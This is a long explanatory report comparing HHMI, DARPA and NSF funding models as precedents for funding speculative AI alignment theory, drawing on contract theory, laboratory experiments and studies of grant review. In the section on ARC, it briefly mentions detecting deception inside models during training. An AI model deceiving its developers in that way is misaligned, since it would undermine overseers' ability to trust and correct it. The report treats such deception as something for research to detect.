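# Basic-science funding models as precedents for supporting speculative alignment theory

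## Speculative alignment theory and three ways of funding science

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend. Today's leading systems are neural networks, programs with billions of numerical parameters that a training process adjusts until the outputs score well on some measure. Nobody specifies the resulting behaviour in advance or can reliably infer it from the parameters afterwards, so a system may score well for reasons its developers would dislike if they knew them. Much alignment work is experimental, with researchers training a model, probing it and changing the training. A smaller part is mathematics or conceptual argument about advanced AI in general, including kinds that do not exist yet. "Speculative alignment theory" is a fair name for this part because its use is uncertain and probably far off.

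Science funders have long faced the problem of paying for research that may help only after many years, or never. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) funds selected scientists for long terms. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) gives officials wide discretion over whole programmes. The Division of Mathematical Sciences at the US National Science Foundation (NSF) spreads small peer-reviewed grants across a discipline. Alignment funders have arrangements that resemble each of these, so they may be able to learn from how the older models have performed.

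### Two examples of the theory

Agent foundations is the theory of idealised reasoning and decision-making agents. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, has pursued it most prominently. The field rests on the idea that nobody can show a machine's goals to be safe without first knowing what it means for a machine to have goals, hold beliefs and reason about itself. One problem it studies is what probability a limited reasoner should give to an unproved statement, such as that a digit of pi too distant for anyone to compute is a 7. Textbook probability theory does not answer this because it assumes a reasoner who already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, which no real machine does. In 2016 MIRI researchers proposed an answer called logical induction, which treats the reasoner's probabilities as market prices and requires that no trader with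 a fast enough strategy can make unlimited profits from them while risking only a limited sum. They proved that an algorithm meeting this requirement exists, but it is far too slow to use and does not describe any AI system now running.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), another nonprofit, begins with neural networks as they are. It has described its focus as trying to combine mechanistic interpretability, which means working out what the computations inside a network do, with formal verification, which means proving that a program meets a specification. A full proof about a large network looks hopeless, so ARC looks for a heuristic argument, a formal explanation that predicts the network's behaviour from its structure without the certainty of a proof. A reader's comment on *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* describes this explanation in statistical terms, as specifying which parts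 of the system one may treat as noise, or as independent of each other, given the observations so far.

An example shows why this could be useful. Suppose a model does damage only when two conditions hold at once, and each holds for one input in a hundred thousand. If the conditions are independent, the model fails on one input in ten billion, and a tester who feeds it random inputs will probably never see a failure. Someone who understands the network well enough to know that the conditions are independent can estimate each probability separately, with about a million inputs apiece, and multiply them. According to Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) is currently seeking a method whose predictions about a network's outputs are certifiably at least as accurate as estimates from sampling. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* outlines the eventual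 goal, which is for developers to be able to describe the algorithms inside a model while it trains, flag deception, and train against the flags. That goal is some way off. ARC reports fairly general methods for one family of problems, those that reduce to the expected value of a random product, and its executive director calls the agenda "an ambitious bet" in *Returning to ARC*.

### Three things a funder does not know

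A funder of either programme cannot be sure that the researchers will find what they are looking for. Large networks may have no explanations of the kind ARC wants, or none that a feasible search could find. In the debate on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, one defender replies that similar objections would seem to rule out the training of neural networks. A network has too few parameters to memorise separately that apples fall, that pears fall and so on, and an onlooker might have doubted that it could learn when to compress such facts into a theory. This comparison makes the search look less hopeless, but it doesn't help a funder estimate how long the search would take.

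A proven theorem may still have no bearing on real AI systems. In the case of logical induction, the researchers found what they were looking for, but people still disagree about whether it helps anyone build safer AI. ARC faces a similar problem. Its plan needs a mathematically well-defined function that scores a model's outputs as good or bad, and even an excellent method for predicting outputs would not by itself supply one.

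Funders of ordinary science also face this second worry. *A National Institute for High-Reward Research*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, separates technical risk from the risk that reviewers dismiss an idea as irrelevant, and argues that schemes for "high-risk" research mostly address the technical kind. For example, reviewers rejected an early grant application from the team that worked out how to manufacture human insulin, partly because it looked like an academic exercise. But the memo collects rejected ideas that later succeeded and doesn't count those that really were irrelevant, so it supports the distinction better than it supports any estimate of how often dismissed ideas succeed.

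The remaining doubt is about time. The payoff lag of a piece of research is the time from paying for it to the first use of its result. A biological discovery can still cure people if it is first used forty years later. Alignment theory has a deadline, a date after which a result can no longer affect how advanced AI is built, and nobody knows when that date is. Work can also lose its value before the deadline if something else overtakes it. In late 2025, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA, 2025) explained that it had abandoned a planned part of its programme on safe AI because the programme's director had come to expect that ordinary AI progress would soon supply many of the capabilities the agency meant to fund.

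To combine these doubts, let *f* be the chance that researchers find the result, *b* the chance that a result, once found, bears on real systems, and *t* the chance that a relevant result comes in time. The chance that the grant helps in the intended way is then *f* × *b* × *t*. If each factor were 0.3, an invented value, that chance would be 2.7%. Raising one factor can also lower another. A funder who presses for speed may raise *t*, but researchers under pressure tend to pick nearer problems, which may be easier to solve but matter less. For most basic science, *t* is close to 1 and funders can ignore it, which is probably the main reason to be careful about using basic science as a precedent.

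### Who chooses the question, and who controls the work

Fuchs's slide presentation *ARPA* sorts research funders on two axes. The first, for the source of ideas, runs from the investigator to the funder's mission. The second, for execution, runs from freedom for the investigator to power for the funder's programme staff. HHMI and DARPA are in opposite corners, and venture capital and the Gates Foundation are in the two mixed ones.

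HHMI, founded in 1953 by the aviation magnate Howard Hughes, supports biomedical scientists who mostly stay in their own university laboratories. It appoints them for renewable terms of several years and reviews their achievements at renewal, without holding them to a plan. Under this person-based model, the chosen researcher decides what to work on, controls the work and may change course. Evidence on the model's results comes from comparisons of funded and unfunded scientists.

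DARPA was founded in 1958, after the Soviet Sputnik satellite alarmed the US government. Fuchs says it has about 100 people and $3 billion, and that its mission is to prevent technological surprise. Its programme managers, usually called programme directors elsewhere, serve for three to five years. Under the ARPA model, which other agencies have since copied, they design a programme, pick its projects and manage them actively. The funder's side therefore has most of the control on both axes, though less on the first than the diagram suggests. Fuchs describes the manager as the node to which other people's ideas flow. In one example she quotes, a researcher at UCLA showed a manager a plot with two data points on the behaviour of a silicon-germanium alloy. The manager asked for a third, received it by fax the next day, sent a small starter grant, and meanwhile rang a contact at IBM who turned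 out to be working on the same thing. The manager decided that the researchers' question would become a programme.

NSF's mathematics division is not on the diagram. Mathematicians propose problems of their own choosing, other mathematicians review the proposals, and the division funds a share of them for a few years. This is project funding, in which the money pays for a described piece of work. The researcher chooses the question, subject to the approval of peers. It is less clear who controls the work. Reinhardt (2022), in *Fund Organizations, Not Projects*, complains that NSF and its medical counterpart, the National Institutes of Health, rely largely on grants tied to milestones, with heavy reporting and close management. But he is arguing for an alternative and mostly has laboratory research and technology in mind. A proof does not lend itself to milestones, so a mathematician with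 a grant is probably freer than his description implies. NSF mathematics would land near HHMI on the diagram. They differ in the timing of their judgments, since NSF reviews a plan before the work begins, while HHMI selects a person and later reviews their record.

Reinhardt proposes funding organisations, with funders setting only broad aims and leaving the budget to the people who design the research. This option matters for alignment, where some of the largest grants go to whole institutes.

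### The alignment funders in late 2026

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder of AI safety research. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest updated on 1 November whose figures are often best guesses, counts $409 million in grants for 2025 from the two most relevant funds. Staff still find most grants through their own research and some through calls for proposals, but the process is now faster. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that a typical grant now needs only one approval besides that of the person who investigated it. The same post mentions $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that would draw leading mathematicians into AI safety, and $160 million for Resolution,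 a new organisation for rigorous alignment research. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that $52 million of that depends on hiring and computing needs. This is organisation funding in Reinhardt's sense, since the grant is large and comes with few instructions about which theorems to prove.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises giving for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It appoints a dozen or so part-time evaluators, whose ratings feed into its "S-Process", short for simulation process (*SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2024). Applicants propose the work and carry it out. Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a second funder for the 2026 main round, so Moskovitz's money now reaches the field through two of its main channels. According to Manifund, that round's recommendations totalled $63 million across 115 grants.

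Most accounts of alignment funding describe the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) as it was before its managers shut it in August 2026. The managers worked part-time, mostly came from the field, and made small grants, many of them to individuals. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* puts the total at more than 820 grants and just under $35 million since 2017. In *Closing the LTFF*, the fund's head wrote that the managers had more valuable uses for their time, and that some of the grants he was keenest on, including grants to individuals, had brought legal risk to the fund's parent organisation. The LTFF's successor, EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, has full-time staff and typically gives $10,000 to $150,000 to individuals and new projects. None of its grants had become public by the start of November. Its main aim is to get new organisations started, which may leave less room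 for a lone theorist.

Manifund, a nonprofit platform, gives budgets to "regrantors", people who know the field and each make small, fast grants on their own judgement. *Regranting in 2026* reports that thirteen of them gave away $2 million in 2025, and asks donors for at least another $2 million. The platform is active, but it had not settled its next group of regrantors when it published *Who we'd like as regrantors*, a list that included people who had not yet agreed to serve.

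ARIA is a British government agency on the ARPA model, and its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme has paid for mathematics directly. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists work on probabilistic logic and on a branch of category theory, the abstract study of mathematical structures. The programme continues under a new director, Nora Ammann, but is no longer looking for new theory of this sort. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes a turn towards cybersecurity in response to the pace of AI progress, and the call ARIA opened in September 2026 is for security software with machine-checked proofs, built in eight-week cycles.

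Newer funding sources complicate this picture slightly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the £27 million Alignment Project, which has made its first 60 awards. A German foundation says its GTR AI Safety Fund, which has €50 million for the next three to seven years, backs people rather than set projects. DARPA and NSF now fund the field themselves through AI Forge, a joint programme for university research on topics such as interpretability and control, with one-year awards of about $1.5 million.

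### What a precedent has to share

Even when two funders look alike on Fuchs's diagram, one's experience can guide the other only if whatever made the older arrangement succeed or fail is also present in the new case. HHMI chooses from many biologists with long publication records. If its success rests on that choice, a funder of agent foundations, with few proven researchers to pick from, cannot copy its long grant terms and expect the same results. DARPA often has a customer in the armed forces, and Fuchs lists reaching the market without a public customer among the ARPA model's difficulties. The customers for alignment theory would be AI developers, most of them private companies. NSF's method needs enough competent reviewers who are neither the applicant's collaborators nor rivals for the same money.

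The measure of success must also apply to alignment theory. Studies of science funding mostly count papers, citations and patents because those are easy to count, but a theorem about idealised agents could be heavily cited without making any actual AI system safer. The evidence must also include a comparison with what similar people would have done under other funding. Such comparisons are scarce, and the Federation of American Scientists memo finds virtually no rigorous evidence on whether top-down or curiosity-driven funding does better.

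Historians of science credit a funder with a discovery whether it proved useful after five years or fifty, which is reasonable for most purposes. But a funder who expects advanced AI within ten years needs to know how much of the benefit arrived within ten years of the funding, and totals over a funder's whole history do not show this.

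## Models and experiments on rewarding exploration and reviewing novel work

People who defend long grants with no fixed plan usually argue that researchers will not try anything new if one bad year can end their funding. Economists have modelled this argument and tested parts of it in experiments. The model centres on a choice between exploration (trying an approach whose chance of success is unknown) and exploitation (continuing with one whose chance is known). Manso's *Motivating Innovation* (2011) sets out an influential version of the model and shows what conditions the argument depends on. Some of these conditions are doubtful for alignment theory.

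### When a new method is worth trying

Suppose a researcher has a known method that succeeds half the time in each period, where a period might be a year or the length of a grant. A new method has a 0.3 probability of succeeding 90% of the time and a 0.7 probability of succeeding 10% of the time. The first try of the new method therefore succeeds with probability 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34. This is well below 0.5, so a researcher with one period left should use the known method.

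But the researcher also learns from the first try. After a success, the probability that the new method is good rises from 0.30 to about 0.79, and the chance that it succeeds again rises to about 0.74. After a failure, the chance of success next time falls to about 0.14, so the researcher should go back to the known method. Over two periods, starting with the new method gives 0.34 expected successes in the first period and 0.34 × 0.735 + 0.66 × 0.5 = 0.58 in the second. The total of 0.92 is still worse than the 1.00 expected from the known method. To break even over two periods, the first try would need a success chance of about 0.40, if a success were as informative as it is here. The researcher should therefore give up at most about 0.10 expected successes (0.50 − 0.40) in the first period for the sake of the information.

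With more periods, the researcher has longer to use what the first try taught.

| Periods | Expected successes, known method throughout | Expected successes, new method first with the option to switch back |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 2.11 |

The new method is barely worth trying with three periods left and clearly worth trying with four. Exploration therefore becomes less worthwhile as less time remains, even if nothing else about the research changes.

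Now suppose the funder renews the researcher only after a success in the first period. The known method gives a 50% chance of renewal and the new method gives 34%, so a researcher who wants renewal picks the known method, however many periods would follow. A researcher who also cares about later successes does best to use the known method first and explore after renewal, provided that no more reviews follow.

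Harsh reviews do not always discourage exploration. In the example, an early test discourages it because the known method is more likely to pass. If the funder instead dismissed the researcher after any failure, in any period, the known method would be a poor way to survive, because it fails half the time. The new method would give slightly more expected successes over four periods, about 1.01 against 0.94.

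### Manso's contract

In Manso's model, a researcher works for two periods and in each can use the known method, try a new one or shirk. The funder sees only whether each period ended in success or failure. Both methods take effort, while shirking takes none and has the lowest chance of success. The funder announces in advance what it will pay for each possible sequence of results, and looks for the cheapest set of payments that will make the researcher try the new method, keep it if it succeeds and drop it if it fails.

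The cheapest contract pays nothing for a success in the first period. A payment then would mostly reward the known method, which is more likely to succeed at first. Waiting also gives the funder better evidence, since a researcher who has found a better method will probably succeed again. The funder pays researchers who succeed twice, and also those who fail and then succeed, because otherwise nobody would have a reason to work after an early failure. A researcher who fails and then succeeds therefore earns more than one who succeeds and then fails.

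Sometimes the funder should even pay for failure. Manso calls exploration "radical" when an early failure is better evidence that the researcher explored than two successes in a row would be. In the worked example, a first-period failure has probability 0.66 under the new method and 0.50 under the known one, while two successes in a row have probability 0.25 under either. This exploration is radical because only the early failure is evidence that the researcher tried the new method. If the new method also takes enough extra effort, the funder has to pay for early failures to get anyone to try it. Such payments attract people who would fail by doing nothing, so the funder must also reward repeated success to make real work worthwhile. Speculative alignment theory probably counts as radical, since early failure is the most likely outcome of most attempts.

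The funder also has to commit to the whole contract at the start. If it can only promise payments one period at a time, paying for early success leads the researcher to use the known method, and paying for early failure leads the researcher to shirk. Manso shows that when the new method takes enough extra effort, no series of short contracts will produce exploration. When it takes less, short contracts can work, but they cost the funder more than a long one would. For work with known methods, short contracts do just as well as a long one. Two one-year grants are therefore a poor substitute for a two-year grant of the same total if the purpose is to get somebody to try something new.

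Promises to tolerate failure are hard to make believable. Manso retells the case of Bank of America, which used 25 branches to test new services and gave the team in charge a target failure rate of 30%. In the first year, only 10% of the tests failed. The team's leader explained that the rest of the bank would not accept the team if it failed too often.

Feedback is probably the hardest of Manso's conditions to meet in alignment theory. The researcher in the model has to change course after a failure, so they have to know that they failed. Manso considers a funder who can judge the first period's result better than the researcher can, and shows that this funder must share its judgment if it wants exploration. In alignment theory, the funder may have no judgment to share. A proof that is still incomplete after two years might be hopeless or half finished, and a theorem that has been proved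 may have no bearing on real systems. In the worked example, a researcher who never learned how the first try went would lose 0.16 expected successes by making it and gain nothing, whatever the horizon. Theorists rarely learn so little, because a failed proof often shows what a better one would need. Still, the case for tolerating failure depends on researchers learning from it, and they probably learn more slowly in theory than in a laboratory.

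Manso's paper shows that the threat of dismissal discourages shirking but also encourages the use of known methods. If shirking is the main problem, the funder should dismiss some people whom it would otherwise be worth keeping, but if researchers are mainly retreating to safe topics, it should keep some whom it would otherwise be worth replacing. Retreat to safe topics seems the bigger worry for alignment theory, because few people go into an obscure branch of mathematics to avoid work. A funder would still find it hard to tell whether someone who had an unproductive year was idle or unlucky.

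Manso's model assumes that the funder already knows how able the researcher is. *Optimal Contracts for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2016) studies the harder case in which only the researcher knows this, which is closer to the position of someone funding newcomers to alignment theory. Manso also assumes that the funder sees only results, but he notes that a funder with some evidence of what the researcher did would use that as well. A grant-maker who can follow the mathematics can read drafts and reward a serious attempt directly, and would then need to rely less on payments tied to success and failure.

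### A lemonade stand in the laboratory

Manso and two colleagues later tested these ideas in the field using HHMI's long appointments. Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, did a cleaner test in the laboratory, where they assigned contracts at random. Subjects ran a computerised lemonade stand for 20 periods. In each period they chose the stand's location, the price, the lemonade's colour and the amounts of sugar and lemon, and then learned their profit. A letter from the "previous manager" described a reasonable strategy in the business district and mentioned that he had never tried another location. The school was the most profitable location, but the manager's recipe did badly there. Subjects who moved to the school had to make large changes to at least two other choices before they earned as much as they would have with the manager's strategy,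 so they usually went through some periods of low profit first.

In the main comparison, 144 people worked under one of three contracts. One group received a fixed wage of 50 francs a period, in a laboratory currency where each franc was worth one cent. Another received half of all their profits. The exploration group received half of their profits from only the last ten periods, so early failures did not reduce their pay. Another 149 people, split into two groups, had the exploration contract, but the experiment would end after ten periods if their profits up to then were below 800 francs. One of these groups would receive 250 francs if that happened, which Ederer and Manso call a golden parachute.

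| Contract | Choices away from the default location, periods 1–10 | Subjects at the school in the final period |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 60% | 60% |
| Share of all profits | 51% | 40% |
| Exploration | 82% | 80% |
| Exploration, with threat of termination | 47% | 45% |
| Exploration, with threat and golden parachute | 59% | 65% |

(The final-period figures for the two groups under threat leave out the subjects whose experiment ended early.)

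The exploration group also had the highest average profit, at 111 francs a period, compared with 102 for the fixed-wage group and 96 for the profit-share group. Although its members earned nothing in the first half, they spent about as long on their decisions then as the people who earned a share of profits from the start.

Participants in the fixed-wage group were paid the same whether or not they failed. They explored a fair amount, but only 55% of them kept careful records of what they had tried, compared with 82% of the exploration group. The effect of Manso's contract therefore seems to come partly from tolerance for failure and partly from the prospect of a later reward. An unconditional stipend for a theorist is more like the fixed wage than like Manso's contract, unless something at the end of the grant depends on what the theorist found. For many researchers, reputation may play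 this role, though the laboratory experiment had no equivalent.

Ederer and Manso checked whether subjects had simply read the contract as a hint about the best strategy. They showed 70 new subjects both the exploration contract and the profit share, and had each roll a die to decide which applied. Of those who got the exploration contract, 69% ended at the school, compared with 39% of those who got the profit share.

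They also ran a second experiment in which 30 people prospected for gold. One mountain yielded 100 nuggets half the time. The other was either rich, yielding 100 nuggets every time, or poor, yielding none. When subjects knew the second mountain had a 35% chance of being rich, 24 of the 30 tried it first under the exploration contract, compared with 9 under a share of all revenue. When the chance was only 5%, hardly anyone tried it under either contract, and 17 of the 30 people on the exploration contract stayed at home in the first period. At 5%, an employer would have expected to earn about 59 nuggets from the exploration contract and 76 from the revenue share. At 35%, the exploration contract was better for the employer, by 91 nuggets to 87.

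These results receive less attention than the lemonade stand experiment, but they matter more for speculative theory. A funder who thinks a theoretical programme has a 5% chance of success faces the 5% case, in which the exploration contract earns less than the ordinary profit share. The funder could still defend the contract by arguing, perhaps rightly, that a success in theory would be worth many times as much as a success in ordinary work. But both of Ederer and Manso's mountains pay 100 nuggets, so their experiment does not test how people behave when the rare success is much larger.

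There are other reasons not to carry the percentages over to research that takes years. Sessions lasted about an hour, people earned $24 on average, and nobody's career was at stake. Subjects saw an exact profit after every period, which is feedback that theorists lack. A better location also existed, whereas a large neural network may have no explanation of the sort ARC is looking for. The experiment does support the direction of the effect, which is that early performance tests push people towards the familiar option when it passes those tests. Even this rests mainly on groups of about fifty to eighty people. Huang, Jiang and Li (2026), in *Replication of "Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?"*, registered a repeat with at least 379 subjects in China and 144 in the United States. The registry still listed it as ongoing in March 2026.

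### Starting many projects and stopping most of them

The model in *Fostering breakthrough technologies* (Vilkkumaa et al., 2015) seems to support the opposite conclusion. In it, an organisation can review projects part-way and abandon some. The paper finds that an organisation seeking the highest expected value across its whole portfolio should start fewer projects and fund them for a long time. If it instead wants as many exceptional projects as possible, it should start a large number and abandon most of them. These aims conflict most when the initial evaluations are very uncertain but become accurate soon after the projects begin.

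Some invented numbers show why the accuracy of the review matters. Suppose a funder can pay for twelve project-years, a project takes two years, and one project in ten would turn out to be exceptional. If the funder chooses six projects and pays for both years, it can expect 0.6 exceptional results. If it starts nine and keeps three of them after the first year, a perfect review would raise this to about 0.9, but a review no better than chance would lower it to 0.3. Starting nine projects is worthwhile only if the review keeps an exceptional project at least two times in three.

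A biologist's pilot experiment might allow a review that good, but a year of work on the foundations of agency probably would not, at least if the reviewer has to judge whether the finished theory will bear on real systems. Parkkali (2024), in *Risk-informed project selection for developing breakthrough technologies*, extends the model and points out that the funder also bears the costs of evaluating more projects and loses what it spent on those it abandons. He adds that the original model assumes many independent projects. A funder that backs ten projects that all depend on the same doubtful premise has spread its risk much less than it may think.

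Vilkkumaa and colleagues' model takes the supply of projects as given, but real applicants know the stopping rule and can adapt their proposals to it. Ederer and Manso's results show how large this effect could be. When they added the threat of termination to the exploration contract, the share of early choices away from the default fell from 82% to 47%, and the share of remaining subjects who finished at the school fell from 80% to 45%. A research funder that plans to start many bold projects and keep the best might therefore end up funding many cautious projects instead.

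However, Ederer and Manso set the 800-franc threshold at a level that subjects could reach without exploring, and they say their prediction depends crucially on this. A funder seeking breakthroughs would presumably not keep a project just because it had produced some competent papers. If safe projects are sure to be dropped too, a researcher gains nothing by proposing one. The reply is therefore strong against reviews that count early output, but much weaker against reviews that only an exceptional project could pass. But reviewers who cannot yet tell which projects are exceptional are likely to fall back on counting output.

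The golden parachute may be a partial remedy. It was worth 250 francs, half of what the fixed-wage group earned in ten periods, and it raised early exploration from 47% to 59%. More of the people who had it missed the threshold (27% compared with 18%), but a difference of this size could easily be chance. An alignment funder could do the same by promising six or twelve months of further salary to anyone whose project it stops.

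In both models, it is also best to abandon bad lines of work quickly, and Manso's researcher drops the new method after one failure. Manso differs from Vilkkumaa and colleagues over who loses the money when this happens. A theorist with person-based funding can give up on a failing idea and keep the salary, but one on a project grant with a stopping rule loses the salary by admitting that the idea has failed, and so has a reason to hide the failure for as long as possible. This matters for ARPA-style agencies, which rely on being able to stop projects part-way, especially where the researcher understands the state of the work much better than the funder does.

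### How reviewers score novel proposals

*Funding Risky Research* attributes the amount of risky work in science to the choices of agencies, the panelists who advise them, and investigators. Reviewers often decide who receives a contract, so if they mark down unusual ideas, a generous contract will reach mostly conventional researchers. Rejection can also end a line of work, since researchers drop a third to a half of the projects that funders turn down.

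*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) gives that last figure as background to an experiment. The researchers worked with an American medical school on a real call for research ideas about endocrine-related disease, which drew 150 single-author proposals. They recruited 142 evaluators from inside and outside the field and randomly assigned 15 proposals to each, for a total of 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. Evaluators did not know who had written a proposal or who else was scoring it, and authors did not know who was scoring them.

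Each proposal went to evaluators whose expertise was at different distances from its subject, so Boudreau and colleagues could measure the effect of distance without knowing how good the proposal really was. Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise, a difference of 1.1 points on a ten-point scale across the range of evaluators. When the researchers simulated a ranking based only on the closest experts, proposals moved by more than 30 places on average. They argue that experts see more of a proposal's flaws, and the results did not fit the suspicion that evaluators were protecting their own interests. The evidence also suggested that the experts' ranking was more meaningful, particularly among the best proposals, so the lower scores are not a reason for funders to avoid experts.

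The proposals that departed furthest from existing work also received lower scores, by a similar amount, though a little novelty helped. *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (2012), an earlier version of the study, estimated that one standard deviation more novelty lowered a proposal's rank by 4.5 percentile points, or about seven places in a list of 150. A drop of seven places would make no difference to most applicants, but it could decide the outcome for someone near the funding line.

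The evidence on novelty is weaker than the evidence on distance because the researchers could assign evaluators at random but could not do the same with novelty, which comes with the rest of the proposal. They used statistical controls, but acknowledge that they cannot rule out that very novel proposals have lower expected results, in which case the evaluators were partly right. The study measured scores and did not track the outcomes of the research.

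This gap would be harder to close for alignment theory. A sceptic of the medical reviewers could wait some years and see which ideas led to treatments, but theories about AI systems that do not exist yet might be tested only after the deadline, or never. The medical evaluators also shared a rough sense of what a feasible study looks like, while reviewers of alignment theory disagree about whether whole approaches make sense. This disagreement might increase the novelty penalty, or just make scores depend on who reviews the proposal. A blind medical competition cannot show which, especially as several alignment funders look at the person as much as the proposal.

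One response to doubts about reviewers is a partial lottery, in which the funder uses review to remove weak proposals and then draws at random among the rest. A novel proposal that loses seven places in the ranking still has the same chance as the others, as long as it stays above the cut. The draw doesn't help a proposal that reviewers dismiss as irrelevant in the first round, which is probably what usually happens to theory they find strange. It also doesn't change what researchers do once they have the money.

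A lottery can also provide better evidence about funding. Because chance determines who wins, comparing winners with losers later gives a fair estimate of what the grants achieved. But detecting an effect on rare outcomes takes many applicants. If 5% of losing applicants would produce an important result anyway and a grant doubled this to 10%, a trial would need more than 400 applicants in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The Long-Term Future Fund made about 820 grants in total, on all kinds of subjects. A lottery among alignment theorists could show within a few years whether a grant keeps people in the field or changes what they work on, but it would be much too small to show whether grants increase the amount of important theory produced.

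## Scientists funded as people compared with scientists funded by project

Because HHMI does not choose its investigators at random, measuring the effect of its appointments requires comparing the investigators with similar scientists who were funded in other ways. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) made this comparison for American biologists in *Incentives and Creativity*, and advocates of person-based funding often cite their results. The scientists in the comparison group were funded mostly by R01s, the standard project grants of the National Institutes of Health (NIH).

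### HHMI's terms in the 1990s and in 2026

The investigators in the study joined HHMI between 1993 and 1995. Most had a first term of five years, though assistant professors got three and full professors seven. At renewal, each investigator submitted five papers and a short proposal for the next term, then defended the work in person before a panel of eminent scientists from outside HHMI. Investigators published 29 papers on average in their first five years but submitted only five, so a long list of minor papers did not help. Anyone the panel turned down received money for two more years while looking for other support.

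Azoulay and colleagues tested investigators' belief that HHMI's first review was lenient. HHMI ended 15.5% of appointments at the first review and 28% of the remainder at the second, so about six in ten investigators passed both. Each additional paper in the top 1% by citations raised the chance of renewal at the second review by about five percentage points, but such papers made no measurable difference at the first. HHMI's practice was therefore close to the contract in Manso's model, which tolerates early failure and rewards later success.

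NIH reviewers expected preliminary results before approving a project, and a researcher who failed to renew an R01 grant lost the money at once. In 1980, the geneticist Mario Capecchi applied to NIH with three projects, one of which was a way of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. The reviewers liked the other two but told him to drop that one because it was so unlikely to work. He put almost all his effort into it anyway, had strong evidence within four years, and later shared a Nobel Prize for the work. He has written that his NIH funding would have stopped abruptly if the data had not come in time. Determined researchers evidently have some freedom to depart from the plan under project grants, but they risk losing their funding if they do.

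Azoulay and colleagues extend Manso's model to show why the freedom to change course should encourage exploration. A researcher who has to stay with the project named in the application cannot drop it if it goes badly, and so needs a stronger reason to propose a risky one. In the worked example, losing the option to switch back to the known method cuts the expected successes from trying the new method over four periods from 2.11 to 1.36, below the 2.00 expected from the known method.

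HHMI's terms have become more generous since the study. Inside Philanthropy's *The Sweetest Funding Gig for Biomedical Researchers Just Got Even Sweeter* reported that HHMI had extended the first term to seven years, and HHMI now says investigators can renew indefinitely if they pass their reviews. Under HHMI's *Investigator Phase-out and Gift Options*, a policy last reviewed in October 2025, an investigator who fails a review keeps a full salary and an unchanged laboratory budget for two years. Investigators who have passed at least two reviews can skip the next one and request a final period of up to five years, but they cannot reverse that choice. The Transmitter's *Howard Hughes Medical Institute to limit eligible universities for Investigator Program* puts the award at about $11 million over seven years.

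HHMI has also changed how it selects investigators. Universities nominated the scientists in the study, but scientists could apply directly to the competition announced in eCALS's *Howard Hughes Medical Institute Investigator Program competition now open* (2019). According to UC Davis Health's *HHMI Competitions*, HHMI holds the competition every five years, for scientists with at least seven years in an independent faculty post. The typical investigator in the study was close to a tenure decision, so HHMI now tends to choose people somewhat later in their careers, when there is more of a record to judge.

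### 73 investigators and 393 prize winners

Azoulay and colleagues left out three investigators who had resigned voluntarily and compared the remaining 73 with 393 winners of early-career prizes such as the Pew and Searle scholarships. Juries of senior scientists choose these winners from similar fields and universities, and they also judge the person, not a particular project. But the prizes are one-off and worth only about a third of an R01, so the winners still have to compete for project grants.

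Because the investigators already had stronger records, the researchers estimated each scientist's chance of an HHMI appointment from earlier publications, NIH funding, type of laboratory, career age and a few other facts. They then gave more weight to prize winners who resembled investigators. A prize winner with an estimated 50% chance of appointment counted nine times as much as one with a 10% chance. They dropped 45 prize winners who had almost no chance, mostly because they had published nothing influential since setting up their own laboratories. They also dropped four investigators whose records were too strong to compare with any prize winner's. They then compared how much each group's output changed after the time of appointment, which removes any fixed difference between the scientists.

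This is their preferred estimate. They also report a plain version, which compares the same before-and-after changes without the weights.

| Papers | Effect of HHMI appointment, plain estimate | Effect of HHMI appointment, preferred estimate |
|---|---|---|
| All | +19% | +39% |
| Top 25% by citations | +24% | +31% |
| Top 5% by citations | +34% | +55% |
| Top 1% by citations | +44% | +97% |

(The paper's introduction gives the last figure as 96%.)

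All of these figures are imprecise because there were so few investigators. For top-1% papers, the standard errors imply a 95% interval of roughly 23% to 215% on the preferred estimate and 8% to 92% on the plain one.

The two estimates also cover different years. The preferred one compares 1986–1994 with 1998–2006, leaving out the years just after the appointments, while the plain one uses every year. For about three years after appointment, the investigators and the weighted prize winners published at nearly the same rate, so a funder who judged the programme then would have seen almost no effect. The investigators pulled ahead only after four or five years. Some of the gap between 44% and 97% may therefore come from the preferred estimate leaving out those early years.

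The researchers also checked whether investigators had changed what they worked on, using the keywords that the US National Library of Medicine assigns to papers. After appointment, the investigators' keywords overlapped about 10% less with their earlier ones than the prize winners' did, and a wider range of journals cited their work. Their keywords were also slightly newer, though on the plain estimate this difference could be due to chance. When investigators applied for R01s, NIH reviewers gave them worse scores than they gave the prize winners. Azoulay and colleagues take this as a sign that project review discourages exploration, though they acknowledge that the investigators may have put less effort into applications they did not need. Their interpretation would fit the novelty penalty in Boudreau and colleagues' experiment.

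### Why the flops matter

Azoulay and colleagues found that HHMI investigators published about 35% more flops than comparable prize winners, as well as more papers that beat their own previous best. They call a paper a flop if it ranks lower by citations, among papers of its year, than anything the same scientist had published before appointment. The flops help answer the objection that excellent papers increased only because HHMI picked people who were about to do excellent work anyway. Scientists whose work was steadily improving should produce few flops, while scientists who take bigger risks should produce more flops and more hits.

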